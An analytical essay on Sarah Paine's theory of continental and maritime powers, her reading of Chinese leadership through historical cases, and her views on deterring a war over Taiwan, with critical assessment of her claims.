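# Sarah Paine on US–China competition, Taiwan and deterrence

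## Who is Sarah Paine, and what does she mean by continental and maritime powers?

Sarah C. M. Paine is an American historian of Russia, China and Japan. She taught strategy for more than two decades at the US Naval War College, the navy's graduate school for officers in Newport, Rhode Island, where she is now William S. Sims University Professor of History and Grand Strategy Emerita. Outside her field, she is known mainly for arguing that states that must defend themselves on land and states that can defend themselves at sea come to hold opposed views of what makes a country safe. She sees the rivalry of the United States with China and Russia as the latest example of that disagreement.

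Paine trained in languages and archives, not in naval affairs. As a graduate student in the last years of the Cold War, she began with Russia, moved on to China and found she could not leave out Japan. She spent a year in the Soviet Union, a year in China after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and about three years each in Japan and Taiwan. She described this career to Dwarkesh Patel in *Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake*, the podcast interview that brought her a wide audience. She said that Russia and China have since shut their archives and that she would not enter either country now. She opens her talks by saying that she speaks for herself and not for the government, the navy or the college. She also acknowledges the limits of her knowledge, and told the economics writer Noah Smith to ask someone else about American shipbuilding and munitions when he raised them in the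 email interview *Sarah C. Paine*.

Paine's theory predates the podcast. She set it out on 1 February 2018 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in *The Strategic Significance of the South China Sea* (2018). That October she gave a related talk at Johns Hopkins University. She applied the ideas of Halford Mackinder and Nicholas Spykman, two classic theorists of geopolitics, according to the Reischauer Center's *China, Russia, and the United States, through the Divergent Security Paradigms* (2018). A scholarly version, *Centuries of Security* (2022), appeared in the *Journal of Military History*.

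The Dwarkesh Podcast released Patel's interview on 4 October 2023. Early in 2025 it added three lectures with interviews, on the war for India, Japan's defeat in the Second World War and Mao's conquest of China, the last on 30 January. A second series followed that year: *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China* on 25 July, *How Hitler almost starved Britain* on 5 September, *How Russia sabotaged China's rise* on 31 October and *Why Russia Lost the Cold War* on 19 December. Her fullest short statement in print is *By Land or by Sea*, an essay in the September/October 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Podcast Digest also summarises, without a date, a lecture on the same subject under the title *Why Putin and Xi can't escape geography*. The dates matter because she spoke under different presidents: Donald Trump in 2018, Joe Biden in 2023 and Trump again for most of 2025.

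### From geography to an idea of security

Paine studies grand strategy, which she defines as the use of every relevant instrument of national power, from the finance ministry to the navy, to pursue national objectives. In her view, the instruments a state can safely favour depend on its location.

Paine told Smith that a maritime power can, if necessary, defend itself mainly at sea, while a continental power cannot. Britain is a maritime power because an invader has to cross water to reach it. France is a continental power because, despite its long ocean coast, it has an equally long border with Germany and the Low Countries that no fleet can guard. Buying a large navy therefore does not make a country a maritime power. Most of the world's states are continental.

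Paine takes six prerequisites for maritime power from Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval officer who taught at the Naval War College in the late nineteenth century: a surrounding ocean, a dense inland transport network, reliable access to the open sea, a dense coastal population, a people engaged in commerce, and a government with stable institutions. Countries on narrow seas, such as the Baltic or the South China Sea, have trouble meeting the access requirement because land or islands lie so close that an enemy can stop shipping in wartime. Paine said in 2018 that neither China nor Germany under Wilhelm II met all six prerequisites.

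Paine argues that a state with dangerous land borders needs a large standing army. It tends to arrange its economy to supply that army, and soldiers in the capital tend to push its institutions towards authoritarian rule. A state protected by water can spend on a navy instead, which is poorly suited to a coup, and leave its merchants freer to grow rich. The evidence for the link to authoritarian rule is thin. Smith raised the militarists of 1930s Japan, Oliver Cromwell, Suharto in Indonesia and the Athenian coup of 411 BC, and asked whether any data showed that maritime powers are less prone to authoritarian rule. Paine had none on coups, but guessed that they are easier where a large army sits in the capital and legal institutions are weak. That would make legal institutions at least as important as geography.

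These positions lead to two ideas of security. Continental powers draw their strength from land, which yields crops and conscripts and puts distance between the capital and the enemy. They see a neighbour as the primary adversary, the state that most obstructs their aims. Maritime powers treat neighbours as customers and rely on wealth, which pays for a fleet and for allies with armies.

Paine mainly criticizes the continental idea for being negative-sum, meaning that the winner gains less than the loser loses, because the fighting ruins what they are fighting over. She gave Patel the example of Russia's seizure of Crimea and part of eastern Ukraine in 2014, which destroyed businesses in the Donbas and most of Crimea's tourist trade. Trade under agreed rules is positive-sum because it makes both parties richer, and the gains compound. If two economies start at the same size and one grows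 at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2, the faster-growing one is about 63 per cent larger after fifty years.

A negative-sum conquest shrinks the total, but it can still leave the conqueror better off if the losses fall on the victims. Paine therefore needs the further claim that conquest no longer benefits even the conqueror, and she bases it on the Industrial Revolution.

### Why industry favoured trade

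In the Hudson talk she granted that the continental way was highly effective before industry, when land supplied both the goods a ruler could sell and the peasants he could conscript, and when sustained economic growth was almost unknown. Steam, factories, banks and insurance then let states grow richer without taking anything from a neighbour, and states that already lived by trade adapted fastest. Nationalism spread from revolutionary France and made subject peoples harder to hold.

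Sea transport then became much cheaper. Paine credits Malcolm McLean, the American trucking businessman who put containers on ships, with cutting the cost of loading from $5.86 a ton to $0.16. She estimates that the longest train carries perhaps 600 containers, while the largest ships carry more than 21,000, according to Podcast Digest's summary. Ships can also sail around a hostile country that a railway would have to cross.

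In *Foreign Affairs* Paine gives figures for the result:

- About half of the world's people live by the sea.
- Coastal areas create roughly two-thirds of global wealth.
- Ships deliver 90 per cent of traded goods, measured by weight.
- Undersea cables carry 99 per cent of international communications traffic.

The first number, the coastal share of the population, is imprecise. Paine had earlier told Smith of an article that put it at 80 per cent, and the gap presumably comes from different definitions of how far inland the coast extends. Measuring trade by weight also emphasises ore and oil over microchips, which travel by air. Even if the figures are accurate, they show that the world economy depends on the sea, not that states protected by the sea benefit most from it. China, the world's largest manufacturer, uses the same sea routes.

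Paine argues that China grew rich by joining what she calls the maritime order, or rules-based order. By this she means the trade, treaties and institutions, such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, that protect their members' sovereignty. Any state may join, whatever its geography, and gain some of the safety that the Channel gave Britain. "Maritime" therefore refers both to a geographic position, which nobody chooses, and to a policy, which governments do choose. Japan in the 1930s was an island power that did not follow the policy, while much of the European Union follows it despite lacking the position. This makes the theory more plausible as history but less useful for prediction, because geography then limits what a state can safely do without determining what its rulers will do.

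Paine's view of what China's rulers will do has hardened. In 2018 she wanted to draw China slowly into the international order and said, "I'm not actually worried about China at the strategic level." In *Geopolitics, Cold War Lessons and the Way Forward*, a War College lecture of 28 January 2025, she dated the start of a second Cold War to 2012–14, when Xi Jinping took power and Vladimir Putin first moved into Ukraine. By autumn 2025 she was recommending containment, the policy of limiting a rival's expansion over decades, without a direct war, until it changes or weakens.

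### Two rules for a land empire, and a missing third

According to Paine, successful land empires followed two rules. They avoided wars on two fronts, and they tolerated no great power next door, since a strong neighbour that is friendly now may turn hostile later.

At the Hudson Institute, Paine described how a continental empire deals with its neighbours. It takes them on one at a time, destabilising the rising ones, absorbing the failing ones and keeping buffer zones in between. Ideally, it sets them against each other so that it can arrive late and take what others have already weakened. She interprets Putin's conduct towards the countries around Russia this way, and asks whether the instability along the Russian and Chinese borders is bad luck or the result of such a policy.

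Even when the method works, it leaves the empire among poor and broken states and without lasting allies, because its neighbours eventually understand what it intends for them. The method also lacks a third rule, for when to stop, so these empires tend to overextend, taking on more territory, enemies or commitments than their resources can sustain. In 2018 Paine said only that this may help to explain the repeated collapses in Chinese and Russian history. By 2025 she wrote that continental powers "often" end up overextended, alone and at risk of collapse, with Germany, which broke the two-front rule in both world wars, as a leading case.

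Some continental rulers did stop expanding. Otto von Bismarck unified Germany by 1871 through limited wars, which do not aim to destroy the enemy's government, and then focused on keeping what he had. Paine told Patel that Hitler might have presented himself as Bismarck's successor had he stopped after annexing Austria, though she added that stopping was not in his character. Continental powers therefore tend to lack a rule for when to stop, but much depends on who rules.

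### Conquest by maritime powers

The United States is harder to fit into Paine's distinction than Bismarck, and she raises the case herself. In the Hudson talk she said that the country began as a continental power. Under the Monroe Doctrine, it told outsiders to keep away from the Americas, as a land empire would. It fought Mexico, bought territory from France and Russia, and waged what she called one of the longest counter-insurgencies ever against Native Americans. It changed only in the late nineteenth century, when Mahan argued that wealth and power came from trade.

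Paine does not point out that this conquest helped to make the moat. The United States lies between two oceans, with no great power on its borders, because it took the land in between and then largely stopped. It took much of that land in the 1840s and after, when the Industrial Revolution was well under way, and became very rich as a result. So industrialization alone cannot have made conquest leave conquerors worse off. A member of the Hudson audience made part of this point, saying that by Paine's own account one country had been both kinds of power. Paine talked about Chinese railways and Mahan's list in reply, and did not address the point.

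She has a fuller answer about Britain. She told Smith that maritime empires took places that produced the goods they traded or served as bases along the way, so territory came second to trade. This describes Gibraltar or Singapore, but not India, where Britain governed hundreds of millions of people and kept a large army. And if any land that produces something to sell counts as secondary to trade, no conquest could count as evidence against the theory. She added to Patel that Britain trained lawyers across its empire, which gave the later independent states a footing in international law, and that after 1945 it mostly negotiated its way out, while France fought and lost in Vietnam and Algeria. The point about leaving is stronger, although Britain fought long counter-insurgency wars in Kenya and Malaya before it left them.

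### Is sea power out of date?

The Australian economist John Quiggin accepts the distinction but thinks it is out of date. In *The end of maritime power*, his February 2024 reply to the Smith interview, he argues that the era of maritime dominance is over. In his view, Britain no longer counts for much, and the United States dominates less than it did. Ship speeds have barely risen since the arrival of steam, while aircraft, missiles and telecommunications have advanced enormously. Ukraine, whose own navy lasted a day, humiliated Russia's Black Sea Fleet. He adds that aircraft now carry most high-value goods and that the importance of "vital trade routes" was always overstated.

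The commercial half of this argument is less convincing. Speed is the wrong measure because the change was in cost, which fell by 97 per cent on McLean's figures. The telecommunications that Quiggin contrasts with shipping also depend on the sea, since they run largely through cables on the seabed.

He has more support on warships, including from naval writers. Eric Lies, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security in September 2026, warned in *The Armyfication of the Navy* that fleets have never been more visible or more constrained in their movements. Paine comes closest to answering this in her 2025 essay, which uses the same Black Sea evidence for the opposite purpose. If drones can close narrow seas, she argues, China is in trouble because its ports lie behind them, while neighbours such as Indonesia and the Philippines have other coasts on open water. Her argument works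 for Chinese trade in wartime, but less well for an American fleet that has to cross an ocean and approach those same waters, since cheap missiles favour whoever wants to keep ships out, and China has plenty of them.

Jakub Grygiel (2021) raised a different doubt in *The Limits of Sea Power*, arguing that the most significant clashes between great powers are taking place on land. Paine would largely agree. She has never claimed that a navy can defeat a continental power alone. In her 2018 vocabulary continental powers are elephants and maritime powers whales, and one of the British rules for beating Napoleon was to "rent an elephant", which meant paying and arming a land power that Napoleon threatened more directly. Maritime powers lose fewer lives this way partly because an ally's army suffers most of the deaths. Britain and the United States took the same approach in the Second World War,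 when, by her figures, military deaths were 8.5 million for the Soviet Union, 326,000 for Britain and 295,000 for the United States.

Quiggin also complains that Britain and then the United States wrote rules that suited them, such as freedom of navigation, and turned those rules into sacred principles. Paine had told Smith that the institutions reflect the contributions of all their members and work only to the extent that members obey them. When Smith raised the 2003 invasion of Iraq, she agreed that George W. Bush had damaged the order by acting against the wishes of close allies, though she could not say by how much. In her 2025 essay, she warns that the United States could revert to a continental outlook by erecting trade barriers, threatening its neighbours and undermining global institutions.

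## Why does she expect China's leaders to misjudge their position?

If geography limits what a state can safely do but leaves its rulers to choose, a forecast about China has to rest on the rulers. Paine expects China's leaders to make errors because they want above all to stay in power, and because staying in power worsens the advice they get. She does not think they are fools. She told Patel in their October 2023 interview, transcribed as *WW2, Taiwan, Ukraine, & Maritime vs Continental Powers*, that calling a leader stupid explains nothing because it means giving up on understanding his reasoning.

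### The Party's claim to rule

In Paine's account, the Chinese Communist Party wants to keep its monopoly of political power and will sacrifice growth where the two conflict. Western observers tend to assume that governments serve their populations, so they see a policy that lowers living standards as a blunder.

For some years, economic growth did not conflict with Party control. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao Zedong, freed farming and business enough to lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty while the Party stayed in charge. But growth also produced educated people and large companies, and Paine thinks both eventually want a say in politics. The Party will not give them one. It pays for round-the-clock surveillance and has pushed some of China's most talented entrepreneurs out of their own firms.

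Paine traces the Party's difficulty to older Chinese ideas about what entitles anyone to rule. In her lecture of 31 October 2025, she said that ethical conduct and prosperity were still grounds for legitimacy. She thinks corruption has destroyed the Party's claim to ethical conduct, and a slowing economy is weakening its claim to make people richer. In 2023 she had said that this left only nationalism, but in 2025 she said that it left territorial expansion, and cited incursions into India, island-building in the South China Sea and threats to Taiwan. These are different claims, because a government can stir up national feeling for decades with films, anniversaries and complaints about Japan without taking any territory.

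Taiwan's existence makes the problem worse for the Party. Paine (2025) said in *How Mao Conquered China* that the island is "a rebuke to everything the Communist Party is" because the losers of the civil war "won the peace".

Paine is probably too quick to discount China's prosperity. Official figures still put growth at about 5 per cent in 2024, and she herself said in the October lecture that China's industrial base is several times the size of America's. It is also not clear that a poorer China would be more aggressive. When Patel asked in 2023 whether the slowdown made action against Taiwan more or less likely, Paine said she did not know. Her account of legitimacy explains why the Party talks about Taiwan so much, but not yet why it would attack.

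### What the Party took from Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, set out to save Soviet communism by reforming it and, as Paine puts it, killed the patient. Paine believes that China's leaders drew these lessons from watching him:

- Send tanks against unrest in the streets without hesitating.
- Reform the economy as far as possible, but not the political system.
- Assimilate the minorities. The Soviet Union gave its larger ethnic groups republics of their own, with little real power, and then broke apart along those borders. She offers this as the Party's rationale for what she calls the genocide of the Uyghurs.
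- Put the Party's monopoly ahead of economic efficiency when they pull in different directions.

She infers these lessons mainly from the Party's conduct, which they fit well. But they leave the Party with the problem of showing that it has a right to govern, which elections solve elsewhere. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, she says, the Party rewrote school textbooks to replace class enemies with hostile Japanese and Americans.

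Paine thinks nationalism does harm even when it works. It clouds the judgment of the leaders who use it as well as the public's. Because it is the nationalism of the Han, China's ethnic majority, it repels Tibetans, Uyghurs and Mongols. It also frightens neighbouring countries into working together and looking for a strong protector. The most worrying effect is that it makes an accidental clash harder to calm, because a government that has taught its people to hate the other side will find it hard to back down in front of them. A collision at sea could then turn into a war that nobody had planned.

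The same lecture also gives reasons to expect caution. Xi Jinping belongs to the generation that lived through the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign of the 1960s and 1970s, and Paine says this generation never wants to return to such chaos. She concludes only that it will choose stability over liberty at home, but losing a war is one of the most likely ways to bring chaos back. She also says that Soviet rulers up to Leonid Brezhnev, who remembered the Second World War, added a rule against hot wars to the rules of continental empire. They fought through proxies instead. On her evidence, a communist dictatorship can avoid large gambles for more than thirty years.

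### Why bad news arrives late

Subordinates in a dictatorship have strong reasons to lie to their superiors, as Paine explained to Patel with a Soviet example. Managers who feared running out of parts reported having fewer than they did, so the planners who added up their reports got false totals. Without market prices, the planners also could not tell what labour and capital were worth or what consumers wanted. They misallocated labour and capital, and by the time the leaders noticed, the crisis had begun. Paine places this point late in Brezhnev's rule, so Gorbachev inherited an economy that was already failing.

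She added that military industry turned out to have taken up well over half of the Soviet economy. That figure is doubtful, since the CIA's estimates in the 1980s were nearer 15 per cent, but the gap shows how hard it was for anyone to know the true share.

The part of this argument about prices applies poorly to China, because most firms there buy and sell at market prices and foreigners can check much of the country's output against their own trade figures. The part about fear applies better. In 2023 Paine pointed out that China's foreign and defence ministers had disappeared from public view, and officers who saw that happen have little reason to tell Xi that the army is not ready.

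China also has its own example in the Great Leap Forward. In his introduction to Paine's Mao lecture, Patel asked how Mao, who was shrewd enough to win a civil war when outnumbered five to one, could then order peasants to make iron in their backyards and kill the birds. During the campaign, local officials reported harvests far above the real ones, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

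Leaders can also misjudge when they have good information, which is a different problem from the one in Paine's Soviet factories. Paine said that Stalin knew more than anyone else because he ran several security agencies with overlapping duties, all reporting to him. Yet in 1941, as Patel pointed out, he dismissed reports of German troops massing on his border as British disinformation. In Paine's view, he misread Hitler because he expected an approach that had worked against Japan to work again. She compared this with people's reluctance today to absorb bad news about Putin.

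She also argues that dictators "double down", whereas elections force a country to reassess even when its government will not. Patel objected that Britain and France, both with elected parliaments, fought on through the First World War when losing early would have done them less harm. Paine answered that any peace would have betrayed one of the allies, because their enemies and aims were so different, and that civilians had let generals run the war. She could have added that neither country held a general election during the war. But the Party does sometimes retreat, as it did when it dropped its zero-COVID controls in December 2022, weeks after street protests.

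### Germany, Japan and Nicholas II

Paine's historical cases are mostly of states that were doing well and then ruined themselves. In the simplest case, Germany, she says the economy was growing so fast before 1914 that the country would have dominated Europe within decades through business alone, so fighting either world war was a mistake. She adds that one bad decision left fewer options for the next. Once Hitler had started his war and lost access to the oceans, he was so short of oil that he had to try to seize the Soviet oil fields.

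This leaves out a major fear among German planners in 1914, that Russia was also growing and rearming and would soon be too strong to beat. A power that expects its position to get worse has much less reason to wait. Applying the German case to China therefore requires knowing whether China's leaders expect their position to improve, and Paine's account of the Party does not settle that.

Japan is the case Paine knows best and compares most directly with China. She admires the generation that modernised Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Its leaders held both civil and military posts and knew each other well, but they built no institution to make soldiers and civilians decide together after they were gone. Their successors each rose within a single service. In the 2023 interview, Paine likened Deng to the Meiji leaders and Xi to the men who followed them, though she introduced the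 comparison of careers by saying she was "making this up", as she did not know the details for China.

Japan depended on trade, and the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 and the retaliation it provoked cut the country off from its markets. Many Japanese concluded that they needed an empire large enough to be self-sufficient. In 1931 the Kwantung Army, Japan's force in Manchuria, seized the whole region on its own initiative. Paine thinks Japan would probably have been fine if it had stopped there.

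Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had brought Japan out of the Depression ahead of the West, argued against further conquest. Paine explains his reasoning in her lecture of 23 January 2025, *Why Japan lost WWII*. A war for resources uses up resources, and the conqueror must then pay for years of investment before the captured mines and fields produce anything. He thought cooperating with other countries was a better route to prosperity. In February 1936 rebellious young officers hacked him to death in his home, and later officials who doubted that Japan could afford its wars kept quiet.

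In 1937 Japan invaded China, advancing down the coast and up the Yangtze until it ran out of railway. China did not surrender, and Soviet aid to it increased. By 1941 Japan had suffered 600,000 casualties there, which made withdrawal politically impossible. It then attacked Pearl Harbor and other targets across the Pacific to cut off China's foreign support. Paine calls Pearl Harbor a nearly perfect military operation and a strategic disaster, because it turned the United States from an isolationist country into one determined to destroy Japan. It is her model of a pivotal error, a mistake that makes it impossible to go back to the way things were.

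Bad information played a part. American production figures were public, but Japanese readers dismissed them as propaganda, and officers who had served in Britain or the United States and knew better were not promoted. After losing four of its twelve aircraft carriers at Midway in 1942, the navy hid the losses from the rest of the government for months. But ignorance does not explain the attack on Pearl Harbor. General Tojo Hideki, the prime minister, thought the chances of success were even, and Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack, was less hopeful. Both knew they were gambling and thought every alternative was worse.

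The comparison between Japan and China is weakest on who controls the army. Japan's officers started wars without orders and murdered the ministers who opposed them. Paine told Patel that communist governments are very good at controlling their armies because they place political commissars beside the commanders. Chinese officers are therefore unlikely to act as Japan's Kwantung Army did, and if China repeats Japan's mistake, the decision will probably be Xi's.

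Nicholas II of Russia, by contrast, misidentified his enemy. In 1904–05 he fought what Paine calls a "recreational war" against Japan, in a region that mattered little to Russia at the time. The money should have gone into railways in European Russia, where he would be fighting Germany within a decade. When that war came, Russia could not bring in enough foreign supplies, and bread riots in the capital helped to overthrow him. Paine offers this as a warning to Putin, who is spending his army on Ukraine while China grows stronger behind him. The warning applies less to Xi, unless he has also misidentified his enemy.

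### Death ground

Invaders also tend to misjudge the people they attack. Paine borrows the term "death ground" from Samuel Griffith's translation of Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war. People are on death ground when they believe the enemy will kill them whether or not they fight, so fighting is their only chance of survival.

Her clearest case is the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin had starved Ukraine and shot many of his own officers, and many Ukrainians at first welcomed the Germans. Then the Germans made them dig their own mass graves. Paine says this fused people, army and government and turned a failing state into a lethal enemy. Japanese atrocities did the same in China, which warlords had divided for years. She sees the same effect again in Ukraine, where Russian shells have levelled apartment buildings in the east, where people had been most loyal to Moscow.

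Patel asked why American bombing had not had this effect on the Japanese, even though one raid on Tokyo killed more than 80,000 people. Paine said she did not know, but suggested that Japan was exhausted after fourteen years of war and that its people realized surrender would not mean death. If she is right, whether people believe they can surrender safely matters more than how brutal the invader is.

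Some conquests hold despite resistance. Mao's army entered Tibet in 1950 and built roads so that more troops could follow. China "stayed forever", as Paine puts it in *The war for India*, and gained a region with perhaps 40 per cent of the country's mineral resources. China still holds Tibet, although Tibetans continue to think of themselves as Tibetans.

### Bismarck and the choice of cases

Patel put the main objection to Paine after her lecture of 5 September 2025. He said that Bismarck fought several continental wars and achieved his aims, while Hitler attacked one great power after another and even declared war on the United States, an ocean away. To Patel, Hitler's decisions looked more like one man's madness than the result of a continental strategy.

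Paine replied that the difference lay in their objectives. Bismarck's were limited. He took Denmark's border provinces, which had many German inhabitants, and Austria's influence over the smaller German states, but he did not try to overthrow either government. These gains mattered far more to Prussia than to the losers, so the losers could accept defeat. Paine said Bismarck's one excess was taking Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, which France never forgave. Hitler's objectives were unlimited because he meant to destroy the Soviet state and much of its population.

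This explains Bismarck's success well, but it weakens Paine's argument. If a continental power can do well by keeping its aims small, geography does not doom it, and the outcome depends on whether its leader knows when to stop. She had already said that stopping was not in Hitler's character, which is close to what Patel was arguing.

She also admits that hindsight distorts the record. "You call it a blunder now because it didn't work out," she told Patel, adding that people who get away with great risks are considered brilliant. In October she applied this reasoning even to Hitler's declaration of war on America, saying that nobody in 1941, including Americans, knew how much American industry could produce. This is hard to reconcile with her complaint in January that Japan had ignored published American figures, although peacetime statistics could not have shown the full scale of wartime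 output.

This leads to the charge that Paine's analogies are selective, since a historian who collects disasters will find that rulers who took risks met with disaster. The same states also won wars, including several that Paine describes. Her lecture *How Imperial Japan defeated Tsarist Russia & Qing China* explains how Japan, with 47 million people, beat China, with 400 million, and Russia, with 130 million.

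| State | Wars that paid off | Later wars that went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, then Germany | Denmark, Austria and France, 1864–71 | Both world wars |
| Japan | China, 1894–95; Russia, 1904–05 | China from 1937; the United States from 1941 |
| Russia | Georgia, 2008; Crimea, 2014 | Ukraine, 2022 |
| China | Tibet, 1950; India, 1962 | Vietnam, 1979 |

The successes suggest a better version of her argument, in which easy victories lead rulers to take bigger risks. She says something like this about Hitler, whose early triumphs came against his generals' advice, and about the United States, where the quick Gulf War of 1991 "went to our heads". Four states are too few to show how often this happens, and the bigger risk can come long after the victory, as with Germany, which fought no European war for 43 years after 1871.

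### China's own wars

China's record since 1949 looks more like Bismarck's than Hitler's. Before the 1962 war, Beijing offered to recognise India's claim to the more populous Arunachal Pradesh if China could keep the Aksai Chin plateau, which was almost uninhabited but carried China's best road into Tibet. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, refused. China then attacked while Moscow was preoccupied with the Cuban Missile Crisis, took the plateau and still holds it.

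Paine counts China's war with India as a quick victory with a large hidden downside. Before the war, India had championed China's cause abroad and had little interest in arming itself. Afterward, it doubled its army, to as many as 750,000 men within ten years, and raised ten mountain divisions to face China. She suspects the world order would look very different if the two countries had worked together. This is her best Chinese example of a misjudgment, since China won a plateau but made a lasting enemy of a country that had wanted friendly relations.

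The 1979 war with Vietnam went worse. Paine told Patel that it killed more Chinese in a few weeks than the United States lost in all its years in Vietnam. That is almost certainly wrong, since most estimates of Chinese deaths are below 30,000 and more than 58,000 Americans died, but China's losses were heavy. China has not fought a full-scale war since. Its leaders have preferred to build islands, send coast guard ships and push at borders, which suggests that they learned something from 1979.

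Patel offered a more limited reading of Beijing's motives, arguing that China has said for decades that it wants Taiwan but has not said that it will go on to conquer India, Burma or Vietnam. Paine answered that China has always been a continental empire, that such empires seek territory, and that its new maps claimed Uttar Pradesh. She presumably meant Arunachal Pradesh, the Indian state that China does claim. The maps show that Beijing has unsettled claims beyond Taiwan, but the claim to Arunachal Pradesh is decades old, and China once offered to trade it away.

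Paine's reply about Bismarck is more useful here than her appeal to China's imperial past. His method worked because the losers could live without what he took, as India could live without Aksai Chin. Taiwan's government would cease to exist if China took the island, so by Paine's definition the war would be unlimited for the Taiwanese, even if Beijing saw it as limited.

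## Does she expect a war over Taiwan, and how would she deter one?

Paine does not predict whether there will be a war over Taiwan. When Patel asked in October 2023 what odds she would give over five, ten and twenty years, she answered, "I have no idea." She preferred to weigh the consequences. She said an invasion would certainly do enormous harm, so the United States has to prepare for one. Preparing gives it the best chance of deterrence, which means convincing China that an attack would fail or bring too many losses. Deterrence may still fail, she said, but a country that has prepared will cope better.

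China's leaders have consistently said that they will take Taiwan, and Paine would take Xi Jinping at his word, though she did not know how long he would stay in power. Western readers once dismissed *Mein Kampf* as the work of a crank, but it described Hitler's plans accurately. She argued that even dictators have to tell their people what they want, and that Stalin and Putin both did so clearly.

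Xi's statements are less definite than she suggests. He usually promises to seek "peaceful reunification" and refuses to rule out force, which commits him to the goal but not to an invasion. Leaders can also repeat such promises for decades without acting on them. Chiang Kai-shek, who lost the Chinese civil war and fled to Taiwan in 1949, vowed to retake the mainland until he died in 1975. The China analyst John Culver warned in a 2026 Brookings interview, *Is China's military as strong as it looks?*, that acting on the belief that Xi has already decided on war could make it inevitable.

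Paine's advice to prepare for a war over Taiwan applies however likely the war is, but its likelihood still affects which preparations make sense. A government choosing between missiles it could have in two years and warships it could have in ten needs at least a rough idea of when an attack might come.

### Ambiguity, sanctions and the nuclear risk

Paine told Patel that invading Taiwan would be a pivotal error for China. China would throw away its gains from the maritime order for an island that, in her view, it does not need. She also called a war between the United States and China "the most catastrophic error imaginable", with no winners. She again gave no odds when asked how likely such a war was to go nuclear. She said Americans could not stay calm about wearing masks in the pandemic, so nobody should expect calm after a city is destroyed.

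To avoid both errors, Paine thinks the United States should keep its strategic ambiguity, the practice of not saying in advance whether it would fight for Taiwan. If China conquers the island anyway, she thinks other countries should never recognise the conquest and should shut China out of world trade until it gives Taiwan back. American forces would not necessarily have to fight.

She defended ambiguity with the example of Chiang, arguing that a clear American promise might have encouraged him to act recklessly and pull the United States into a world war. But from 1955 to 1979 the United States had a defence treaty with his government that covered Taiwan itself. Washington restrained him through a separate exchange of notes, in which the two governments agreed to use force only jointly, except in self-defence. The ambiguity of those years mostly concerned small islands just off the Chinese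 coast. So a conditional promise was possible even with Chiang, and today's Taiwan, which has no plans to invade the mainland, should be easier to restrain.

Patel raised the opposite danger, that an attacker will guess wrong. He recalled the Kaiser's surprise in 1914 when Britain went to war over Belgium. Paine said she did not know the details and joked about the Kaiser's intelligence, but did not answer the objection. American policy was already less ambiguous than she implied. Joe Biden, then president, had said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, though his officials insisted that nothing had changed.

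Paine sees sovereignty as the principle at stake. When Patel asked how likely the United States was to fight, she replied that Taiwan has more than 20 million people and that China would probably level its cities, as Russia has done in Ukraine. In her view, the whole maritime order rests on the rule that a big country may not destroy a small one. She added that most countries probably have more people than Taiwan. Most actually have fewer, which helps her argument because more countries would have reason to fear the precedent.

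Patel asked whether an island of 20 million people was worth a confrontation that might lead to nuclear war. Paine answered that defending sovereignty does not require such a confrontation. If China took Taiwan, other countries could refuse to recognise the takeover and could sanction China "from then until kingdom come". This lowers the nuclear risk by keeping American forces out, but it accepts that Taiwan may fall. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940, and they regained their independence 51 years later, so Taiwan's people might wait as long.

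Her principle is also harder to apply to Taiwan than to Ukraine. Ukraine is a member of the United Nations, and Russia had signed treaties accepting its borders. Most governments, including that of the United States, do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and Beijing describes its own claim to the island as "sovereignty". A rule against settling the dispute by force would support Paine's argument better, because a government can accept that rule without recognising Taiwan.

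### China behind its islands

In her lecture of 5 September 2025, Paine described China's geography. She counted 20 neighbours, 13 by land and seven by sea, though the usual count by land is 14. China's ships have to cross narrow seas and pass islands held by other countries before they reach the open ocean. Vietnam, Cambodia and Brunei depend on the South China Sea, so China might be able to blockade them. But Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Taiwan have other coasts on open water, and China would have to send ships around to blockade those.

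Paine again cites the Black Sea as evidence that weaker neighbours can close such waters. Ukraine's drones, aircraft and shore weapons drove the Russian fleet from its main base at Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, farther east. She thinks China's neighbours might do the same to its navy and merchant ships if they bought the right drones and, because their seas are bigger, some submarines.

Her main precedent is Germany. German ships had to leave through the Baltic and the North Sea, with Britain across their path. Britain could therefore blockade Germany, keeping its ships in port and forcing it to live off its own resources and those of the countries it occupied. Germany could not blockade Britain because the Royal Navy would sink its surface ships on the way out. It turned to commerce raiding, attacking merchant ships mostly with submarines, and Britain responded by sending those ships in escorted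 convoys.

The fall of France in 1940 nearly decided the contest. It gave German submarines, or U-boats, bases at Brest and four other Atlantic ports, and the British had to escort convoys 400 miles farther west. Britain imported about half its food, and the Germans came close to sinking more ships than it could spare. American entry made things worse at first, because the US Navy refused to organise convoys and U-boats sank more than a million tons of shipping off the American coast in the first three months of 1942. Then code-breaking, better radar, small aircraft carriers and new escort ships turned the battle in the Allies' favour. In May 1943 Germany lost 41 U-boats, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic.

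Paine concludes that Germany bought the wrong navy. It used its surface ships to take Norway, lost many of them there and had little use for the rest. More U-boats, bought earlier, might have beaten Britain before the United States entered the war. She says China ought to think about this.

Patel objected that the Allies won because American shipyards built ships faster than Germany could sink them, and that China now has the shipyards. Paine replied that taking away the code-breaking, the air cover or the alliance would also have changed the Battle of the Atlantic. She was claiming only that China is more vulnerable to blockade than the United States, not that it would lose a war. That claim is sound, but replacing lost ships matters enormously in a long war, and China now builds about half of the world's merchant tonnage.

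Taiwan's east coast would give China's navy a way out of its narrow seas, as conquering France did for Germany, though Paine does not draw this lesson from the German case. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update, July 17, 2026*, the Chinese military worries about its surface fleet being trapped behind the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. American and Philippine forces have practised closing the strait south of Taiwan. This supports Paine's point about China's vulnerability, but it weakens her 2023 claim that China does not need Taiwan, because China's admirals will want the island more as their fear of a blockade grows.

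A blockade is also an act of war, so China's exposure to one deters Beijing only if it believes someone would fight. Paine said in the same session that the modern answer is sanctions, not blockade. Only ambiguity reconciles this with her argument that the threat of a blockade deters China, because it leaves Beijing unable to rule one out.

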